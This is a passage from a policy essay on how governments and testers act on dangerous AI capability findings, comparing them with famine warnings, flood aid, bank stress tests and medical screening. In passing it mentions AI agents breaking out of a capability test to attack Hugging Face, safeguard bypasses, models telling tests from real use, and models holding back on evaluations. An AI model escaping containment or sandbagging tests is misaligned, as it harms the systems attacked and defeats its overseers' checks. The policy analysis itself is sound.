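The order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine developers' most capable models before release. It provides for classified tests by the NSA and a period for government review (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The order expressly states that it is not intended to create a licensing system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable. The voluntary system had no procedure for a dangerous result, so officials used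 a law that Congress had written for another purpose.

On the day the department lifted the last controls on Fable, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to tell it quickly about serious bypasses. OpenAI took a similar approach with its next models. Officials will therefore learn more, and sooner, but they still have no clear rule for how to respond.

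Laws on reporting differ in what they let the recipient do. As their legislatures adopted them, the main ones work like this:

| Law | What a developer must report | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The risks and safeguards of its most capable models, and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can tell the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing |
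| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can seek fines for breaking the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | The state can seek fines for breaking the law |

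The two American laws mainly cover incidents. A test showing that a model can break into a company is not an incident under California's law, though it might appear in a summary of internal risks. The Office of Emergency Services could read that summary and warn others, but the law doesn't require the office to act or give it the power to stop the model. A developer can therefore comply fully even if nobody acts on the finding.

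The European law comes closest to connecting a report with a response. It authorises the Commission to act if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU, but doesn't set a level of capability at which the Commission must act. The Commission would still have to decide under pressure, but it would know which powers it had. Amodei's proposed law would give the American government a similar power to block models.

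Besides blocking a model, a government might pass findings about its dangerous capabilities to defenders. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a system for doing this. Developers and testers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government, who would judge which reports mattered and send them to the agencies and companies able to respond. Developers would not have to decide for themselves who needed to know, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. But the system would concentrate sensitive information in one office, which would need good security and enough staff to read the reports.

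The United States now has something like this for software flaws. The June order created a clearinghouse for them, presumably GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse that CSIS describes as a model for coordinating their discovery and repair. CSIS wants similar arrangements for biology and nuclear security, but they would have to work differently. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, whereas defences against a new virus take much longer to put in place.

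In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues also examined whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to threats in three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The Fable episode resembled the third scenario, but it involved hacking instead of biology, and the threat was much milder. The government heard about the bypass quickly and could reach the company the same day. It had more trouble judging how serious the bypass was and choosing a proportionate response.

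## What findings do when nothing has been agreed

When the US government stopped Claude Fable 5, officials had a report about the model but no agreed way to respond to it. In early 2026, Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, described benefits of testing that don't depend on such an agreement. Her comments were part of the online discussion where Habryka said he was confused about what METR's work was meant to achieve.

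Barnes says METR's main aim is to stop an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, so its staff keep trying to work out how dangerous current and near-future systems are. They also review companies' safeguards and look for problems the companies have missed. If an AI system does something alarming, METR wants the company to tell others and the incident to be analysed well. Barnes thinks politicians may become much more willing to act, and METR could then help them choose a better response. She wants METR to be "boring and neutral", and to explain rather than persuade.

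She thinks these aims have changed little over METR's history, although she acknowledges that she may once have put more emphasis on if-then commitments. She can now defend testing without those commitments, which is significant because METR proposed them in 2023. Even Habryka thinks that helping people understand what is going on generally does good.

Barnes gave another reason in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She doesn't want a growing gap between the models companies have internally and those that anyone has meaningfully overseen. Outside testing can narrow that gap even if it never triggers a formal response.

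### Planning, shared knowledge and persuasion

A finding could help people write a plan, give everyone the same knowledge, or persuade people who saw no need to act. It may do one of these without doing the others.

A finding helps with planning if it shows people what to prepare for. Mildly worrying findings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Anthropic to prepare weapons filters for its next top model, and the Mythos results showed software companies which flaws to repair. Few people have to believe a finding for this to work, and for the filters, only Anthropic's staff had to. But the people preparing have to learn of the danger early enough to finish.

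Shared knowledge means that everyone involved knows something and knows that the others know it too. A hospital's head of IT may already suspect that AI could break into the network, but probably won't get any money from the board on suspicion alone. Once a government institute has published a test result, the board, the insurers and the regulator can all read it, and none of them can easily claim ignorance later.

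The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to give governments shared knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They made no specific policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about policy can still accept the same account of the facts. Shared knowledge is less clearly good among competing developers, because in the models of races it can make them either more or less careful.

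Persuading sceptics is harder, because they have to accept both the test result and its relevance to the real world. Anthropic's biology results were inconclusive, which weakened its case with governments and other companies, but they were enough for the company to protect its own product.

### Reasons to doubt that testing helps

In *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024), Gabriel Mukobi questions whether testing improves people's understanding of the risks and whether better understanding helps people reduce them. Mukobi lists six ways the first step could fail and four ways the second could. For example, tests may miss risks that arise outside the AI system, or add little to what people would learn by watching the system in use. People who understand a risk may still fail to keep or enforce their commitments. Mukobi also warns that testing could do harm by encouraging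 people to turn a dangerous ability into a weapon, or by taking effort away from other safety work.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause supports the point about commitments. The evidence on watching systems in use is mixed. People probably learned more about OpenAI's agents from the break-in at Hugging Face than from the score the test was meant to produce. But watching Mythos in public use could not have given software companies a head start, because criminals would have had the model at the same time.

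A reassuring result can leave people worse off than no result if they trust it too much. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the chance of danger to 9% if the model was trying its best, but only to 35% if it might be holding back. Suppose a developer with prepared safeguards ignores the possibility that the model is holding back. Without a test, it would switch the safeguards on. After a clean result, it leaves them off because 9% seems too low to justify them. Its average loss is then about 35 units, compared with about 17 if it had switched them on.

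Clean test results are becoming easier to mistake for proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A company can also show clean results to customers and regulators to make a hasty release look responsible. Defenders of testing can reply that a company with no results can offer similar reassurance by saying that nobody has found evidence of danger. Testers can make false reassurance less likely by publishing how hard they looked for dangerous capabilities and how likely they think it is that they missed some.

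Alarming results can help sell a product, since a model described as too dangerous to release also sounds very capable. In a conversation on ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun credited Senator Bernie Sanders with convincing people on the left that AI risk wasn't "a fake marketing tactic". Where that suspicion persists, a company's warning may persuade nobody, even if it is true. Results from a government institute are more credible because the institute doesn't sell the model, but they still give publicity to the company that does.

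Criminals may also learn from an alarming result which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. Mukobi's concern about weapons applies to governments too. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, Trump's June order put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need special treatment. The NSA hacks foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so it could learn from the same test that a model is dangerous and that it is a potentially useful tool. Keeping results secret would be a poor solution, since capable attackers can test a model themselves once they have access. It is safer to tell defenders first and publish the details of an attack later, as Anthropic tried to do with unpatched flaws.

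Each test can also become a reason to wait for the next one. After the inconclusive laboratory trial of beginners, someone who doubted the danger could reasonably ask for a larger trial with newer models, but those models would be old too by the time the results appeared. Governments can limit this delay by deciding beforehand what result would be enough to act on, or by setting a date to decide with whatever evidence they have.

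### How much evidence a government should wait for

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

People argued about this in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety plans. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They feared that major laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted research on how much risk AI adds beyond existing technology,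 and a blueprint that matches possible discoveries, such as a specific model capability, to candidate responses. The governor vetoed the bill and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

The newsletter Transformer pointed out that this blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. It argued that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should say which evidence would make them act, and that anyone who refuses may just want to avoid regulation. It also favoured creating the legal framework early, because a law might take another 24 months after a model crossed a threshold.

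Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that requiring too much evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies publish what suits them, and lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore depend on companies that have good reasons not to produce it. Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics for delaying regulation.

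They complain that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show it is wrong.

In their proposal, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from process regulation, such as a duty to register models, assess their risks or report incidents. The first limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and the second controls how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying a ban, but they think the same uncertainty is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because these produce evidence and usually burden companies much less. They listed 15 such measures and judged in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United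 States one each. California and New York have since added reporting laws of their own.

The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. By 2025, Bommasani and several of the same researchers were also recommending more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside testers, and this time they listed their company ties. The hardest case remains, in which a government has good reports but no agreement on how to respond to them. Some companies fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, so their proposal also relies on findings persuading people.

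### Spring findings and summer incidents

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether findings persuade people, because there were alarming test results in the spring and a real break-in in the summer.

| When in 2026 | What people learned | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were exceptionally good at hacking | Called in the heads of large banks, then on 2 June created a voluntary system for examining models before release |
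| June | Researchers could get past some of Fable's safeguards | Restricted Fable and Mythos 5 for 18 days |
| July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Trump raised the possibility of further controls |
| September | An Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, and Amodei called for a slower pace | Trump rejected the concerns, then signed a voluntary accord with six companies |

The strongest evidence that findings prompted officials to act is the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The National Law Review's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026) describes it as the administration's first formal response to concerns about such models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats it as a sharp change of direction.

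The order's contents are better evidence than its date that the spring findings prompted it. Its tests and clearinghouse deal with hacking ability and software flaws, the subjects of those findings. An administration worried about AI for another reason, such as jobs, would probably have written a different order.

The findings didn't lead the administration to require anything of developers, though. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Mondaq reports that officials cut this to at most 30 days as a compromise between those worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

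Mythos may have persuaded officials more easily than the biology tests did because it found thousands of flaws in real software. Companies could check these flaws, so nobody had to judge whether a simulated task resembled the real danger. If this is why, the Mythos case is weak evidence of how officials would respond to an inconclusive finding about viruses.

After the summer incidents, Trump's position shifted more than once. Semafor reported at the end of July that he had floated further controls on AI development. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", so the break-in was not the only possible influence on him. In September, after Amodei's essay, Trump called the concern a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. Axios reported that he believes the only guardrail AI needs is a strong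 and smart president.

On 29 September he signed the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Congress was also unlikely to act quickly, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

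The White House's response to the incidents wasn't clearly stronger than its response to the findings. The June order and the September accord are both voluntary. The only compulsory measure in the table, the restriction on Fable, followed a report about its safeguards. But inside OpenAI, the broadest halts followed incidents, perhaps because the company had to fix its own systems before it could safely continue.

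### What the public wanted

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before they could have heard of Mythos. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, as is usual, the rise is probably more than chance. But the spring findings and the summer incidents both fell within that period, so we can't tell from the polls which of them mattered. In June, before the break-in, Rice's *Americans say 'too little' AI regulations* (2026) reported that many people thought there was too little regulation.

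Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reports that the share who said so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point difference between polls of that size could easily be chance. The August poll came after the news of the break-in, so the comparison can't show the break-in's immediate effect.

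Other polls are harder to compare. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the Los Angeles Times reported a figure of 64% among American adults. Different organisations may have asked different questions of different groups, so the figures aren't good evidence of a 14-point rise.

The autumn polls show wide support for slowing down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Asked to choose, 73% put safe development above staying ahead of other countries. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that few people want to stop AI completely and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Politicians could therefore cite polls for or against a slowdown.

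### What the timing can show

Sun thinks the break-in changed opinion because it happened in the real world. She says many people in the mainstream media had dismissed warnings about AI as speculation, or as describing things that happened only in artificial tests. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, adds that the story was easy to understand because it resembled forty years of films about rogue AI. If they are right, incidents can persuade people who ignore test results.

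Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI and took part in the same conversation, doubts the public cared much. He suspects many people just thought the break-in was strange. Sun agrees that few people will vote mainly on AI. Her evidence about journalists comes from her own conversations, so it suggests how opinion may have changed, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Public concern could also have had other causes. Sun noticed that in mid-August people were angrier about data centres than about the break-in, and the elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about that anger. In September, the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's essay drew more attention to the danger. Any of these could have raised support for regulation even if OpenAI's agents had never escaped.

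The incident is also difficult to separate from the findings. The agents broke out during a capability test, after months of news about how well AI could hack. Someone who had heard about Mythos in April may have found the break-in more believable in July. The break-in may also have made people take the earlier findings more seriously.

Testers also affected what people knew about the incident. Sun says concern kept growing as new reports showed the break-in was much worse than people had thought. METR published one of these reports in late August. Barnes wants METR to provide this sort of analysis, and it may have mattered more to the public than any test score.

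Testers may also have some influence over the details of a response. Sun expects that most people have no opinion about embedded evaluators or funding for government testing, even if they want somebody to control the companies. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. The public could therefore demand rules and leave experts to suggest what they should contain. But politicians would still have to adopt those suggestions, and they might prefer a voluntary accord.

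An experiment could separate these influences better than a comparison of dates, but nobody seems to have published one on whether evaluation results change the views of officials or voters. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a capability test, a real incident or an unrelated subject, then ask them all about the same policies. About 1,500 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference. Officials would be harder to study because there are fewer of them, and an official who supports a rule in a survey may still vote against it.

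## What other fields learned from warnings without an agreed response

The AI record covers only a few years, and its warnings came too close to other events for anyone to separate their effects. Aid agencies, bank regulators and doctors have dealt with warnings that had no agreed response for decades. They have seen accurate warnings fail and have tried agreeing on a response beforehand, and researchers have measured the results in some cases.

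### Somalia's famine of 2011

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US government, began warning about Somalia in August 2010. It forecast that herding families in the south and centre were likely to become "extremely food insecure" (Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011). In March 2011 it warned specifically of famine (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012). *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from FEWS NET and a partner organisation before the UN declared a famine on 20 July.

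Donors hardly responded to any of this. They had given $309 million to the Somalia appeal by the day of the declaration and $625 million a month later, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. But *Facing famine* reports that deaths had probably peaked before the declaration. The famine killed about 258,000 people, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, and around half of them were children under five.

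Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning services to find out why they had waited. Officials could damage their careers by paying for a crisis that never came, but shared the blame with every other donor if they paid too late. Success was also hard to prove, because a prevented famine looks much like an exaggerated one. But officials could move fast when a crisis reached television. In one emergency, a minister's office told staff to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". The aid agencies were slow too, and didn't ask for more money until after the declaration.

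The US government was paying for the warnings, but its counter-terrorism law also delayed the response. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned most of the large aid organisations. Under the US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group. The government relaxed some of the restrictions once the UN had declared a famine.

Waiting for certainty also wastes money. Bailey cites a study for the British government that estimated early action on a drought in Wajir, a district of Kenya, would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it is worth its cost on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 33% in Wajir or 13% in southern Ethiopia, even before counting any lives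 saved.

A response plan would have specified who had to decide what to do about the warnings, and when, and it would have set aside money for them to spend. Bailey suggests that donors release the money in stages, starting with small sums for measures that are useful even if the rains come, then releasing more at agreed triggers such as a failed rainy season. This would have dealt with the officials' reluctance, but somebody would still have had to change the American rules and negotiate with al-Shabaab.

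Somalia's later droughts killed fewer people than the one in 2011. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates 79,600 excess deaths in 2017–2019, when agencies responded more actively than in 2011, and 71,100 in 2022–2024. Better responses may explain some of the improvement since 2011, but the droughts also differed, and the estimate for 2022–2024 ranges from 28,200 to 125,100. The death toll was about the same in the last two droughts even though data and response times had improved, so Ouchtar and colleagues conclude that early warning and early action aren't enough by themselves.

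Money is still a problem. *UN agencies warn Somalia at risk of renewed famine* (Donmez, 2026) reports that when the agencies warned in May 2026 that a district in southern Somalia was at risk of famine, donors had provided only 15.2% of the money for that year's response plan. By November the risk was receding in nearby Baidoa, according to *SOMALIA* (2026), an update from the IPC, which grades hunger crises, but millions of Somalis still faced severe hunger.

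### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

In 2020 the UN tried a different approach on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh by having its agencies agree on a trigger, a response and a source of money before the flood season. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed.

On 4 July, forecasters put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood at more than 50%. This was the first trigger for preparations, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning poor households to check their details. On 11 July, the water level forecast for five days ahead passed the second trigger, 85 centimetres above the government's danger level, which committed the WFP to paying. It sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak, and 23,434 households received enough money for about two weeks' food. In 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the severe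 flood peaked.

The WFP had no time to assign the payments at random. It used only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households on the same lists whose bKash accounts didn't work got nothing, although almost all of them had access to some mobile payment service. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that the WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded for this reason, and compared the two groups within the same villages.

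| Outcome | Households without the payment | Households selected for it |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Had an adult who went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Average satisfaction with life, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

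The figures on going without food come from a smaller survey five months after the payments, so they depend on people's memories. The other figures come from a survey after 10 to 12 weeks. By five months, children in the two groups were eating about equally often, but adults in the households selected for payment were still eating better.

The households that were paid were slightly better educated, and they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early, because the other households were never paid, rather than being paid the same amount after the flood. Only 60% of the households without the payment said they had received any early warning, so the payment may also have helped by acting as a warning, since people who suddenly received emergency money could guess that a flood was coming.

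Still, the plan made the aid faster. Donors in Somalia had to decide again whether to pay after each new bulletin, while the agencies in Bangladesh had decided before the river rose. Families that might have known about the flood but had no money could then buy food or move their animals. Some payments, however, didn't go out until 30 July, after the flood had peaked.

### Publishing which banks are weak

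A warning can also do damage if nobody is ready for the reaction to it. Regulators faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when they ran stress tests to estimate whether banks could survive a deep recession. The US Federal Reserve published its results in May 2009, and the Treasury stood ready to provide capital to banks that couldn't raise enough from investors. European regulators ran their own tests that year and kept the results secret. The next round, which they published in 2010, was weaker, especially on the banks' exposure to government debt.

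Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) offer an explanation in *Runs versus Lemons*. In their model, each bank knows whether its own assets are good or bad, but lenders don't. Every bank needs to borrow to make a profitable investment. If lenders think many banks have bad assets, they charge every bank a high interest rate. Banks with good assets then give up their investments because borrowing is too expensive, and the credit market can freeze. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the slang for bad used cars, which buyers can't tell from good ones.

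A stress test helps lenders identify the strong banks, but depositors also learn which banks are weak. If a weak bank's depositors all withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its assets at a loss and can't make its investment. The government therefore has to choose between a frozen credit market and a run on the weak banks, unless it can guarantee deposits.

In an invented example, a country has seven strong banks and three weak ones, and its credit market has frozen. If the government publishes the test results, each strong bank can make an investment worth 3 units, for a total gain of 21. But each weak bank suffers a run that destroys 10 units, for a total loss of 30, so publishing leaves the country 9 units worse off. If the government also prevents the runs by guaranteeing deposits, and the taxes needed to fund the guarantee do 3 units of damage, publishing leaves the country 18 units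 better off.

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that raising twice as much tax does four times the damage, and that raising a given sum does more damage when a government's finances are weak. A government that can easily afford a rescue should therefore publish more. It may even spend less on rescues, because good information can restart lending without them. A government with weak finances may keep the results vague to avoid a run, and then have to subsidise lending instead. They find that this can cost the government more on average if it is cautious and doesn't know how many of its banks are weak.

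The history fits the model. Most observers think the American tests helped restore confidence, and the European Central Bank ran a much stricter review in 2014, after Europe had created rescue funds. But these are only a few episodes, and the two economies differed in many other ways. The contrast between the first American and European tests also prompted the researchers to build the model, so it isn't independent evidence that the model is right.

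The American plan made it safer to test the banks properly. In the earlier worked examples, a missing response made a test worthless to the developer. With banks, a missing response gives the government a reason to run a weak test or none, and Faria-e-Castro and colleagues note that results are hard to conceal once they exist. An AI testing institute would be in a similar position if it found a flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone could repair it.

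### Screening healthy people for disease

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a book that still influences decisions about screening. In it, Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for deciding whether to look for a disease in people who feel well. Three of them concern the response. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients.

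The policy on whom to treat matters because many diseases have no sharp boundary. If doctors screen for high blood pressure without agreeing what to do about slightly high readings, they will find thousands of people with such readings and each doctor will have to improvise.

These criteria protect people from results that can't help them. Suppose doctors screen 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, using a test that catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. The test finds 90 people with the disease and gives false alarms to 495 without it. If doctors can treat the disease, the false alarms may be worth accepting. If they can't, those 495 people face worry and further tests, and the other 90 learn they have a disease that nobody can treat.

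A diagnosis can be useful even without a cure. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, may want a test before deciding whether to have children, though others prefer not to know. In the mid-1980s, doctors could test for HIV before they had any effective drug against it. Blood banks used the test to reject infected donations, which protected people who would otherwise have received the blood.

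A strict requirement for an accepted treatment before testing would be a mistake in AI, because a finding can help defenders even if nobody knows how to make the model safe. Doctors can also develop a treatment before they start screening, by studying patients who already have symptoms. With AI, waiting for the equivalent of symptoms means waiting for somebody to get hurt. The rule about borderline cases applies better to AI, since companies have often had to decide what to do about a model that might be dangerous.

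### Where the comparison with AI fails

The trigger in Bangladesh worked because forecasters knew the river well. Floods recur, so forecasters can compare past forecasts with what the river did and adjust the trigger if it gives too many false alarms. Pople and colleagues credit decades of investment in forecasting, along with helpful geography, and say that the benefits of paying early shrink as forecasts get worse. AI capabilities are new, so there is no record of how often a model that took over a simulated network went on to cause a wave of attacks, and by the time one exists, developers will have replaced the model. Hacking offers the best chance of setting triggers from experience, because real attacks happen every day, while biological catastrophes are too rare.

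Some false alarms also do more damage than others. If the flood hadn't come, the WFP would still have given money to poor families who needed it. An organisation that patches its software after a false alarm about AI also benefits, since the patches protect it against ordinary criminals. A company that pauses its work after a false alarm loses months and may gain little. The success in Bangladesh is therefore a better argument for automatic warnings, patches and filters than for automatic pauses.

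Unlike a flood forecast, a published finding about an AI system can affect the hazard, because developers and criminals can respond to it. The banking case is closer to AI in this respect, because depositors react to the test results. A developer can also decide not to finish or release a dangerous model, whereas aid agencies can't stop a monsoon.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is who does the measuring. FEWS NET didn't cause the drought or make money from it. The Federal Reserve tested banks that had taken the risks, and Faria-e-Castro and colleagues point out that a government doesn't share an individual bank's conflict of interest. An AI company often tests a model it built and plans to sell, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A trigger like the one in Bangladesh would be much less reliable if the person reading the river gauge lost money whenever the water was high. AISI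 doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it can't make a company strengthen its safeguards and has no rescue fund for organisations that an attack might hit.
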